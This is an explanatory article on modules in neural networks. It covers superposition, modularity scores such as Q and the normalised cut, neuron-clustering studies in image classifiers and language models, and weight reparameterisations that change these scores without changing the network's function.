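# Modules in neural networks: clustering neurons, features and interactions under superposition

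## Neurons, features, superposition and modules

A neural network is modular if its parts interact more within groups than between them. For example, a network that recognises both faces and handwriting might have one group of parts for each task, with very little interaction between the groups. Modularity matters most in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Engineers design a network's training procedure but not what the network learns, so they have to discover its internal organisation afterwards. If the network is modular, they can study it one module at a time. Whether it is modular depends on what counts as a part, and the obvious choice, the single neuron, is doubtful.

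### Neurons and features

A typical network is a stack of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, its activations, and each place on the list is a neuron. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies these activations by learned numbers called weights, one per activation, then adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. This is commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of this kind with attention layers that carry information from one position in the text to another.

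If a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1, its state is a point in a plane, three units along one axis and one unit along the other. The state of a layer with a thousand neurons is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The coordinate system with one axis per neuron is called the neuron basis.

The plane has many directions besides its two axes, and a network can use any of them to store information. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the text being in French, and researchers usually model a feature as a direction. The farther the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. When several features are present, the network adds up their directions, each scaled by its strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason to expect this format. A neuron in the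 next layer can pick out a direction in one step, through its weights, while a more complicated code would take several layers to read.

The model is an approximation. Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, though the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that several correlated one-dimensional features could produce the same circle. There is also no satisfactory definition of "a property that the network represents". Elhage and colleagues considered three candidates: any function of the input, any property a human would understand, and any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network. They leaned towards the last but admitted that it was slightly circular.

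Researchers expected features to line up with neurons because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes in a ReLU layer different from other directions. Such coordinates are called a privileged basis. Some neurons do line up with features, and Elhage and colleagues cite neurons in image classifiers that detect curves. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, and in large language models neurons that respond to only one feature seem to be rare. Attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, have the same problem. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks do not naturally divide into the components that their architecture names.

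### Three features in two neurons

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving overlapping directions to features that are rarely active together. Earlier interpretability papers had speculated about this, and the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements is even older. Elhage and colleagues first clearly demonstrated superposition in trained networks. They trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list.

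The smallest case that shows the whole mechanism has three features, A, B and C, in a layer of two neurons. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, and each feature takes only zero or positive values. To read a feature back, we measure how far the layer's activation vector extends along that feature's direction, then apply ReLU. The cosine of the angle between any two directions, which measures their overlap, is −½. An active feature therefore produces a false reading of minus half its strength on each of the others, and ReLU sets negative readings to zero.

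| Active features (strength 1) | Activations of the two neurons | Readings of A, B, C before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −½, 0.87 | −½, 1, −½ | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | ½, 0.87 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, recovery is exact. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer is in the same state as when none is active. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

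The scheme depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then on 99% of the inputs where any feature is active, only one is, and it can be read perfectly. If each were active half the time, two or more would be active on four out of seven of those inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that this trade-off affects what trained networks represent. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and a layer of two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

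Shi and colleagues calculate how much ReLU helps to recover two features that point in opposite directions along a single neuron. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, a ReLU readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

In the table, the first neuron gives 1 for A and −½ for both B and C, while the second gives 0 for A and opposite values for B and C. Neither neuron represents a single feature, and rotating the three feature directions together doesn't change this. A neuron gives 0 for a feature only if the feature's direction is perpendicular to the neuron's axis. Two directions in a plane that are perpendicular to the same axis must be the same or opposite, but the feature directions are 120 degrees apart. Every neuron therefore responds to at least two of the three features.

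Wide layers are much less cramped than this. For d directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, cannot fall below

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

That floor is ½ for three directions in two dimensions, and the propeller reaches it. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, it is about 0.03. A network may not come near the floor, but the space has room for many features that barely interfere with one another.

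### Superposition in language models

All this shows that superposition can happen. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result would carry over to real networks, and four years later this is still unsettled.

Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, so they are only weak evidence for it. Suppose two features lie along the axes of two neurons. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by feature directions rather than neurons. Their definition requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work the survey reviews, also found that polysemantic neurons can form in networks with enough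 neurons to give every feature its own, because random initial weights can start several features on the same neuron.

There is better evidence, though none of it is decisive. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) studied the early layers of Pythia, a family of open language models, and found single neurons that respond to many unrelated word combinations. For one compound word, the sum of three such neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from the other combinations they observed. Superposition would produce this pattern, but they did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, have found millions of directions, many of them easier to interpret than neurons. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that autoencoders can also find interpretable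 directions without superposition. They conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Shi and colleagues also list the question as open, since none of the trained networks in their survey has a count of recoverable features to compare with the width of the layer.

Polysemantic neurons make modules harder to find whatever causes them, but the remedy depends on the cause. A rotation undoes the 45-degree mixing and gives each feature its own axis, but no rotation can give three features their own axes in a two-dimensional space.

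### Modules and how to score them

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as splitting a network into parts, proposing what each part does and testing the proposal. Modules would make all three steps less work. A thousand units have 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the units fall into ten groups of a hundred, and the groups barely influence one another, 49,500 pairs lie inside the groups and the 45 pairs of groups need only a light check.

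To look for modules, researchers usually turn the network into a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. In the simplest version each neuron is a node and each weight is an edge, with the size of the weight, ignoring its sign, as the strength of the edge. A partition puts every node into exactly one group. The modularity score Q then compares the connection weight inside the groups with what chance would put there:

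Q = (e₁ − a₁²) + (e₂ − a₂²) + … , with one bracket for each group.

Here e₁ is the share of the graph's total edge weight that lies inside group 1. Every edge has two ends, and a₁ is the share of all edge ends, counted by weight, that belong to nodes in group 1. If one cut every edge in the middle and rejoined the ends at random, both ends of an edge would land in group 1 with probability a₁², so that is the share to expect by chance. (Some studies use a different measure, the normalised cut, which adds up the share of each group's connection weight that leaves the group.)

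If two groups have equal total weight and no edges between them, each holds half of the edge weight and half of the edge ends. Each group then contributes ½ − ¼ to Q, so Q is 0.5. If a fifth of the edge weight runs between the groups instead, each e falls to 0.4 and Q falls to 0.3. If half of the weight runs between them, Q is zero, which is no better than chance. Putting all the nodes into one group also gives zero, because e and a are then both 1.

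Q is a score for a particular partition, so a network that divides well can still get a low Q if the partition is bad. A single Q quoted for a network is normally the highest score found by a search over partitions. That score is little evidence of modules by itself, because random graphs also have partitions that score above zero.

A high Q is evidence of structural modules, which are groups with few or weak connections between them. Interpretability researchers mostly want functional modules, where each group does a separate job, and a network can have one kind without the other. For example, a network might contain two identical copies of a smaller network and a final step that averages their outputs. The copies are connected only through that step, so Q is high, but they do the same job. Conversely, two groups might have strong connections that run only through neurons that never fire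 on real inputs. Q is then low, although in practice the groups work separately. Because measuring connections cannot show what the groups do, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching a group off and seeing which abilities the network loses.

Q also depends on what the nodes are, as the 45-degree example shows. Suppose a network copies each of two inputs to its own output through a middle layer of two neurons without ReLU. If each input has its own neuron, the graph is two separate chains, and Q is 0.5. If we rotate the directions in the middle layer by 45 degrees and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate, the network computes the same function, but each neuron now has edges of equal strength to both inputs and both outputs, and no partition of the graph scores above zero. If the middle layer's nodes are the two features instead of the two neurons, Q is 0.5 again. Do real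 networks whose neurons look tangled also have clear modules in some other set of units?

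## Clustering neurons by their weights and activity

Researchers first looked for modules among neurons, and modules made of any other units have to improve on those results. They have grouped neurons mainly by the strength of the weights between them or by how similarly they behave. Most of this work appeared between 2020 and 2024, and much of it studied small image classifiers. It is now mainly of historical interest, but newer methods still rely on similar graphs and baselines and share some of the same problems.

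### From weights to a normalised cut

Daniel Filan and colleagues described the weight-based method, which needs no data, in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). It uses the simple graph described earlier, with neurons as nodes and the sizes of the weights as edge strengths. Input pixels and output scores are also nodes. The graph leaves out biases, which are constants that neurons add to their inputs, and neurons with no remaining weights.

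The next step is to score a partition. For a group X, let W(X) be the total strength of the edges that leave the group. Let vol(X) be the total edge strength at the group's nodes, so that an edge inside the group counts twice, once at each end. For a partition into k groups, the normalised cut is

n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ).

A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network. Suppose a fifth of the edge weight runs between two equal groups, as in the earlier example where Q was 0.3. Each group has 0.4 of the edge weight inside it and 0.2 leaving it, so its volume is 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, and the n-cut is 0.2/1 + 0.2/1 = 0.4. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that crosses its boundary, which is 20% here.

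A network has far too many partitions to try them all. Spectral clustering finds a good one, though not always the best, by turning the graph into a set of points. Imagine writing a number xᵢ on each node i. If Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between nodes i and j, the sum over all edges of

Aᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

is small when strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. Writing the same number everywhere makes the sum zero but tells us nothing, so the algorithm looks for k independent ways of numbering the nodes that keep the sum small for the size of the numbers. These are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A holds the edge strengths and D holds each node's total edge strength on its diagonal. Each node now has k numbers, which serve as its coordinates. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the points into k compact groups. If the graph consisted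 of k disconnected pieces, all the nodes in a piece would land on the same point, and the groups would be obvious.

Like a high Q, a low n-cut can arise by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, clustered the shuffled network in the same way, and repeated this 320 times. A shuffled layer contains exactly the same weights as the trained one, but in random places. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffled copies, the arrangement of its weights must be contributing something. By chance alone this would happen about once in 320 tries. (The shuffles don't solve every problem: the n-cut also depends on how the weights are scaled, even when rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged.)

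### Trained networks against their shuffles

The 2020 experiments used fully connected networks, in which every neuron has a weight to every neuron in the next layer, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The networks learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). After ordinary training, the researchers pruned the networks by gradually setting 90% of the weights to zero, because pressure to minimise connections is a plausible cause of modularity in living things. They trained ten networks on each dataset, and another ten with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They then divided each network into four clusters.

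| Dataset | Dropout | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

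Most of the networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles. The CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were an exception, and five of those ten were less clusterable than all their shuffles. Poor accuracy on new images doesn't explain this, because the CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout were hardly more accurate, at about 42%.

The differences are also small. In the best case, Fashion-MNIST with dropout, about 43% of a cluster's connection weight went to neurons outside the cluster, compared with 50% in the shuffled networks. For MNIST without dropout, the figures were 50% and 51%. Filan and colleagues called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Seven networks out of ten can be more clusterable than all their shuffled versions even though half of the connection weight runs between clusters.

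They also tested whether training produces clusters regardless of what the network learns, by training networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and none of twenty clustered better than all its shuffles, though four of another twenty did after much longer training. With only 3,000 images, the ten networks without dropout memorised every label. All ten clustered better than their shuffles, by about as much as the Fashion-MNIST networks without dropout had. Clusters therefore seem to form mainly when a network fits its data. But random labels have no natural sub-tasks to divide between modules, so a network can become clusterable even when its task has no such parts.

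Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, extended the measurements to convolutional networks, which scan small filters across an image. In these graphs each node is a channel, the output of one filter. The new experiments used twelve clusters, 50 shuffles and five networks in each condition, so their n-cuts are not comparable with the earlier ones. This table counts the networks that beat all 50 shuffles:

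| Network and data | No dropout, unpruned | Dropout, unpruned | No dropout, pruned | Dropout, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| VGG (a larger convolutional design), CIFAR-10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The original result therefore holds up well for fully connected networks but mostly fails for the convolutional networks the team trained. The team also tested six image classifiers that other researchers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. All six were more clustered than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, but again the differences were small. In VGG-16, 65% of a cluster's connection weight crossed its boundary, compared with 68% in the shuffles. In ResNet-50, the figures were 34.4%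 and 34.9%.

Penalties on large weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, had erratic effects. None of the twenty fully connected networks trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. The pruned MNIST networks trained with L1 had a mean n-cut of 10.1, compared with 2.7 for their shuffles. With an L2 penalty, which mainly shrinks the largest weights, the n-cut sometimes fell almost to zero because a few small groups had become nearly disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks because the score was a poor measure of the bulk of the network.

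The results were similar for 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, but with two clusters none of forty pruned networks beat all its shuffles. With two clusters, the algorithm was probably just separating early layers from late ones, and shuffling weights within a layer leaves that division intact. If all the remaining weights were the same size, cutting between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34, close to the averages of between 0.31 and 0.33 for both the trained and shuffled networks.

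If clusters reflect a division of labour, tasks that are easy to divide should produce more of them. To test this, the team put two digits side by side in one image. In one version, the digits always belonged to the same class, so either half was enough to give the answer. In the other, the answer was the last digit of their sum, so the network had to recognise both halves and could do so separately. On the sum task and its Fashion-MNIST counterpart, all twenty networks were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, compared with thirteen of twenty when the halves matched. But the n-cuts of the networks trained on sums were not consistently lower than those of the networks trained on matching halves.

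A second test went against the hypothesis. The researchers mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines for the network to count, and expected it to become more clusterable than networks trained on either task alone. Instead, its n-cut fell between theirs. They thought this result might not generalise, because the line images were so artificial. (They also found ways to make networks more clusterable on purpose, which is a separate subject.)

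### Testing whether a cluster has a job

Beating the shuffles is at most evidence of structural modules. To learn whether a cluster has a job, researchers have to interfere with it.

In an early attempt, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* divided a Fashion-MNIST network into ten clusters and switched off the part of each cluster that lay in a single layer. It counted a part as important if the part contained at least 5% of the layer's neurons, and if switching it off reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than switching off any of 100 random groups of the same size in that layer. Some parts met all three criteria, but many were too small or had little practical effect. The paper warned that the work gave "almost no understanding" of what the modules specifically do.

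Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, made the test more systematic. They clustered neurons either by their weights or by the correlations between their activations, then compared the part of each cluster in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. Every kind of network they tested contained more unusually important or coherent clusters than expected by chance. But in a VGG trained on CIFAR-10 and in ResNet-18, switching off a cluster did no more damage on average than switching off a random group, whichever clustering method they used.

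They also looked for signs that the neurons in a cluster belong together. For each cluster they generated an image that activated its neurons as strongly as possible. In most cases they could excite a cluster more strongly than a random group of neurons, which suggests that its neurons respond to related features. But the damage from removing a cluster was rarely concentrated on particular classes, so if the clusters have functions, they are probably not specific to one class, such as recognising shoes. The tests do not show what other functions the clusters might have, and Hod and colleagues recommended them only for finding groups that deserve a closer look.

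### Neurons that respond alike and neurons that act alike

A different approach ignores the weights between neurons and groups neurons that have similar functions. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared several ways to do this. They treated the neurons of one layer as nodes and the similarity of each pair as an edge, then searched for the partition with the highest Q. These edges don't represent interactions, because two neurons in the same layer of such a network never influence each other directly, however similar they are.

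There are two broad kinds of similarity. Upstream similarity depends on how neurons respond to inputs, and downstream similarity depends on what they do to the output. The study used two measures of each kind:

| Measure | When two neurons count as similar |
|---|---|
| Covariance (upstream) | Their activations vary together across inputs |
| Input sensitivity (upstream) | The same small changes to an image affect both |
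| Output sensitivity (downstream) | Small changes to either one affect the output scores in similar ways |
| Loss Hessian (downstream) | The effect of one on the network's error depends on the activation of the other |

For output sensitivity, for example, the similarity of neurons i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = | average over inputs of (∂y/∂hᵢ) · (∂y/∂hⱼ) |,

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and y is the list of output scores. Each derivative is a list that records how much every output score changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. The dot product is large when the two lists are large and point in similar or opposite directions. The researchers used each measure both as it stands and in a normalised form that stops very active neurons from dominating, which makes eight measures in all.

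The researchers trained 270 small networks on MNIST with different amounts of dropout and weight penalties, discarded 21 that learned poorly, and used 500 untrained networks for comparison. The upstream measures largely agreed with one another, and so did the downstream measures. But upstream and downstream clusters had little in common, even in the same layer of the same network, and training made them only slightly more similar. The researchers had expected all eight measures to find roughly the same clusters.

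For example, suppose two neurons both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the score for 9 and the other lowers the score for 7. They are similar upstream but different downstream. Two other neurons might respond to different forms of 7, one plain and one with a crossbar, but both raise the score for 7, so they are similar only downstream. The clustering algorithm doesn't determine whether a module should contain neurons that detect the same thing or neurons that serve the same purpose, so a claim that a layer has functional modules is incomplete until it names the kind of similarity. Lange and colleagues were unsure whether MNIST has a meaningful modular solution, but they expected the mismatch between upstream and downstream similarity to appear elsewhere.

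Lange and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the most striking finding about weights. Dropout greatly increased Q, especially for the upstream measures, but barely changed the number of clusters. They concluded that dropout made the neurons within each cluster behave like near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. They wrote that this has "little to do with the common-sense definition" of a module, and suggested that it might explain why dropout also lowers the n-cut. This is plausible, because copies would tend to have strong weights to the same neurons and so could fall into the same cluster. If so, some of the best scores in the first table reflect redundant neurons more than a division of labour.

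### Neuron clusters in language models

The networks discussed so far all classified images. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a forum post from a 2022 research training programme, looked for modules in OPT-125M and OPT-2.7B, two open language models from Meta. Its ideal test was to remove everything except the parts responsible for writing code, after which the model would continue a passage of Shakespeare with code.

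The post set aside graph measures such as Q because an attention layer is hard to represent as a graph of fixed size. The number of possible connections between positions grows with the text's length, and no length is an obvious choice. With a single token (a word or part of a word), the layer has no other positions to carry information from.

The first alternative was to look for bottlenecks. If modules pass only short summaries to one another, the output should at some point depend on just a few combinations of the inputs. The post tested for this by counting the independent directions in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a block's outputs with respect to its inputs. It found no clear bottleneck in the attention blocks. The whole model was even harder to test, because each block adds its result to its input and passes on the sum, so the original input always has a direct route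 to the output. Even for one block, the matrix at full length would have needed about 1.4 terabytes.

The second alternative compared the models' activations on ten texts: four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. In some layers, activations were more alike for texts of the same kind, though the news articles showed little of this. The post concluded that it had no strong evidence either way, which seems right. Similar texts could produce similar activations even in a network with no modules, so this measure could not have settled the question.

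Later studies of transformers focused on the neurons between the attention layers. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that most neurons specialise mainly in one function and that neurons can be grouped by function. It also found that the grouping stabilises early in training, before the individual neurons do.

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) removed neurons from the language model Mistral 7B. For each kind of text, they ranked neurons by their activity on that text compared with ordinary text, then removed the top ones until accuracy on that text fell by about 20%. Removing the biology neurons reduced accuracy on college biology questions to 75% of its original level but left predictions of computer code intact. Other groups were less separate. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers cut accuracy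 on proceedings of the European Parliament to 44% of its original level, a much larger drop than removing the neurons chosen for the proceedings caused.

Pochinkov and colleagues also repeated the selection in an untrained copy of the model, and the overlaps between the neurons selected for different kinds of text partly resembled those in the trained model. An untrained network has learned no functions, but similar inputs still tend to activate the same neurons. An overlap between two subjects' neurons is therefore weak evidence of a shared module unless it clearly exceeds the overlap in an untrained network.

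The largest recent search groups neurons using both their activity and their estimated effect on the model's output. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they estimated the size of every neuron's effect on the prediction by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the log-probability of the model's preferred next token with respect to that activation, ignoring the sign. They kept the five neurons with the largest estimated effects in each layer and connected neurons that appeared together across prompts more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm then split this graph into communities at six levels of granularity.

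A community had to pass two main tests on new prompts. Switching off its neurons had to change the model's prediction considerably, and switching off the other neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged. The second test left on a few neurons that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of prompts. A further check made sure that the community's layers mattered for the prediction. One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel after "an".

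Communities of at most 128 neurons passed for at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. This is a much stronger kind of evidence than a low n-cut, because it shows particular groups of neurons do something specific. But a community passes if it accounts for the contribution of the tested layers, which can be a small part of the whole computation.

Shilov and colleagues also made a shuffled baseline by swapping neurons between communities within each layer. In a smaller comparison on one million prompts, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones covered 2.9%. When the researchers chose neurons by derivatives alone, coverage was 6.3%. When they used activation alone, it was between 2.5% and 2.7%, no better than the shuffle, so activation does not seem to be enough to find the groups that matter, at least for this purpose.

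The method may miss groups for many reasons, such as too few relevant prompts, so 10.3% is not an upper limit on what small groups of neurons can explain. The clustering is also restrictive because it puts every neuron into exactly one community at each level of fineness. A neuron that takes part in several computations can therefore appear in only one of the groups it works with at that level. Pooling the six levels allows some overlap, but each partition still separates neurons that may work together.

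## Changes of weights that leave the function the same

Weight-based clustering uses a network's weights as they are, but many different settings of the weights give the same output for every input. Researchers call a change from one such setting to another a reparameterisation. Such a change can lower a modularity score from 0.5 to zero.

### Rotating and scaling two chains

The copying network from the first section is small enough to check by hand. When all its weights are 1, its two inputs reach their outputs through separate chains, and Q is 0.5. Its hidden units are linear, with no ReLU or other nonlinear function.

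Let W₁ be the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the matrix of weights out of it. The outputs are W₂W₁ times the inputs. For any invertible matrix C, we can replace W₁ with CW₁ and W₂ with W₂C⁻¹, and the product stays the same because C⁻¹ undoes C.

If C is a rotation by 45 degrees, all its entries have size 0.71, and so do those of its inverse. Each hidden unit now has an edge of strength 0.71 to both inputs and both outputs. To see why no partition of this graph scores above zero, suppose a group contains a share u of the hidden units and a share v of the inputs and outputs. It then has uv of the edge weight inside it and (u + v)/2 of the edge ends, so it adds

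uv − ((u + v)/2)² = −((u − v)/2)²

to Q, which is never positive.

We can also start from the original two chains and multiply the first hidden unit's input weight by 10 and its output weight by 1/10. The chains are still completely separate, but the first now has 10.1 of the total edge weight of 12.1, a share of 83%. For two groups with no edges between them, Q is 2p(1 − p), where p is one group's share of the weight, so Q falls to 0.28. Larger factors push it towards zero, even though the chains stay separate.

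Swapping the two hidden units, along with all their weights, only changes their labels and leaves Q at 0.5. (This is different from the shuffling that Filan and colleagues used as a baseline, which moves individual weights and changes the function.)

### Why ReLU allows scaling but not rotation

A positive factor never changes a number's sign, so multiplying by 10 before ReLU gives the same result as multiplying by 10 after it. The scaling therefore works for ReLU units as well as linear ones.

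A rotation does change signs. Suppose the hidden units of the two chains use ReLU and the inputs are 1 and 0. The original network outputs 1 and 0. In the rotated network, the hidden units receive 0.71 and −0.71. ReLU sets the negative number to zero, so the outgoing weights can no longer undo the rotation, and the network outputs ½ and ½.

The only invertible matrices that have the same effect before ReLU as after it, on every input, are those that reorder the neurons, scale them by positive factors, or do both. The axes of a ReLU layer are therefore fixed except for their order and scale, which makes its basis privileged. The axes of a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word when it enters a language model, are not fixed in this way. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could multiply the embeddings by a random invertible matrix, undo it in the next weights, and have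 an identical model with completely different coordinates.

A privileged basis makes it meaningful to ask whether features line up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they do. A ReLU network can learn weights that make every neuron respond to a mixture of features, and its neuron graph will then look tangled even though nobody has rotated the activations. We can still describe the layer's activations in rotated coordinates without changing the network. But ReLU doesn't act on each of those coordinates separately, so we can't simply build another ReLU network with the rotated directions as its neurons.

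### Neurons that always fire together

The rule against mixing ReLU neurons has an exception for synchronised neurons, which are all on for exactly the same inputs (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*). When these neurons are on, they pass on their weighted sums unchanged, as linear units would, and when they are off, they output zero.

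One can therefore mix the neurons in the group, as long as the mixtures turn on and off for the same inputs as the original neurons. An invertible mixing matrix C with no negative entries is enough to ensure this. When the group is on, all its weighted sums are positive, so the mixtures are positive too. When the group is off, none of the sums is positive, so none of the mixtures is either.

Suppose the two inputs in our example are always positive or negative together. We can then mix the two ReLU units with

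C = (2 1; 1 2),

where the semicolon separates the rows. Each hidden unit now has an input weight of 2 from its own chain and 1 from the other. The output weights, which undo the mixing, have sizes ⅔ and ⅓. A third of the edge weight runs between the chains, and their Q drops to 0.17.

| Change to the hidden layer | Hidden units for which the outputs stay the same | Q of the two chains |
|---|---|---|
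| None | Any | 0.50 |
| Swap the two units | Any | 0.50 |
| Scale one unit by 10 and 1/10 | Linear or ReLU | 0.28 |
| Mix the units with C = (2 1; 1 2) | Linear, or ReLU units that always fire together | 0.17 |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | Linear | 0 |

Unlike the other changes, mixing synchronised neurons preserves the function only on the data where they are synchronised. A new input could switch one neuron on and leave the other off. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect exact synchronisation to be common in real networks, but they argue that if two neurons differ noticeably on only a few inputs, mixing them changes the network's behaviour only slightly.

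### Attention heads and the residual stream

Transformers contain several places where no nonlinear function fixes the choice of coordinates. One is inside an attention head, where a matrix W_V extracts information from each position in the text and another, W_O, writes it into the position that receives it. Between these steps, the head only takes weighted averages over positions, which work the same way in any coordinates. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, only the product W_O W_V affects the output, so W_V can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if W_O is multiplied by its inverse. A single coordinate inside a head is therefore a poor choice of node for a graph, and using the whole head or measuring connections with the product is safer. If two heads always attend to the same positions, their contents can also be mixed with each other, much like those of synchronised neurons.

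A second pair of matrices, W_Q and W_K, determines where the head attends. They too matter only through a product, W_QᵀW_K, so rotating both together leaves the function the same. This symmetry is not exact in every transformer. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) had to remove biases and a step that normalises queries and keys to test it.

The largest shared space in a transformer is the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its result to. If we rotate everything the layers write into the stream and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, every layer receives the same input as before. If layers read the stream directly, any invertible matrix would work in place of the rotation. But most transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it, which restricts the choice of matrix.

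In a common version called RMSNorm, the network divides the stream's vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation preserves the vector's length, so it doesn't change the divisor, whereas stretching the vector along one axis would. The gains treat each coordinate differently, which breaks the symmetry, but they can be absorbed into the weights of the layer that reads the result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) therefore lists rotation of the residual stream among a ReLU transformer's symmetries only if the gains have been absorbed. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. A rotation must then leave that direction unchanged, unless the subtraction is also absorbed into the weights.

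### Does the normalised cut correct for scaling?

It mostly does not for the networks that Filan and colleagues measured after ordinary training. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by 10 makes the corresponding edges in their graph ten times as strong.

This has no effect on the normalised cut of two completely separate chains, because the cut is zero whenever no edge crosses between the groups. Suppose instead that each hidden unit uses ReLU and has an extra edge of strength ½ to the other chain's output. A fifth of the edge weight then crosses between the groups, as in the earlier example, so the n-cut is 0.4 and Q is 0.3. Multiplying both hidden units' input weights by 10 and their output weights by 1/10 leaves the function the same, but the crossing edges shrink to 0.05 each and the input edges grow to 10. The n-cut falls to 0.01 and Q rises to almost 0.5. The network now appears to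 consist of two nearly separate modules, even though each hidden unit still has substantial influence on both outputs.

Filan and colleagues corrected for this problem in one setting, when they trained networks with an explicit penalty on poor clusterability. They expected training to reduce the penalty by shrinking some weights, which would not make the network "any more modular in any real sense". After every training step, they therefore rescaled each hidden neuron so that its input weights and bias, taken together as a vector, had length √2, and multiplied its output weights by the inverse factor. This gives every scaled copy of a network the same weights and so the same score, but the score still depends on the chosen length. In the example with crossing edges, a length of √2 gives an n-cut of 0.29 and a length of 1 gives 0.4.

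They made a partial correction in convolutional networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel according to how much it varies across the training data. They built the graph from the weights with this rescaling included. This removes one arbitrary factor, since multiplying the weights before the normalisation does not change its output. But the normalisation also has a learned scale and offset for each channel, and one can still change the graph by multiplying both by c and dividing the next layer's weights by c.

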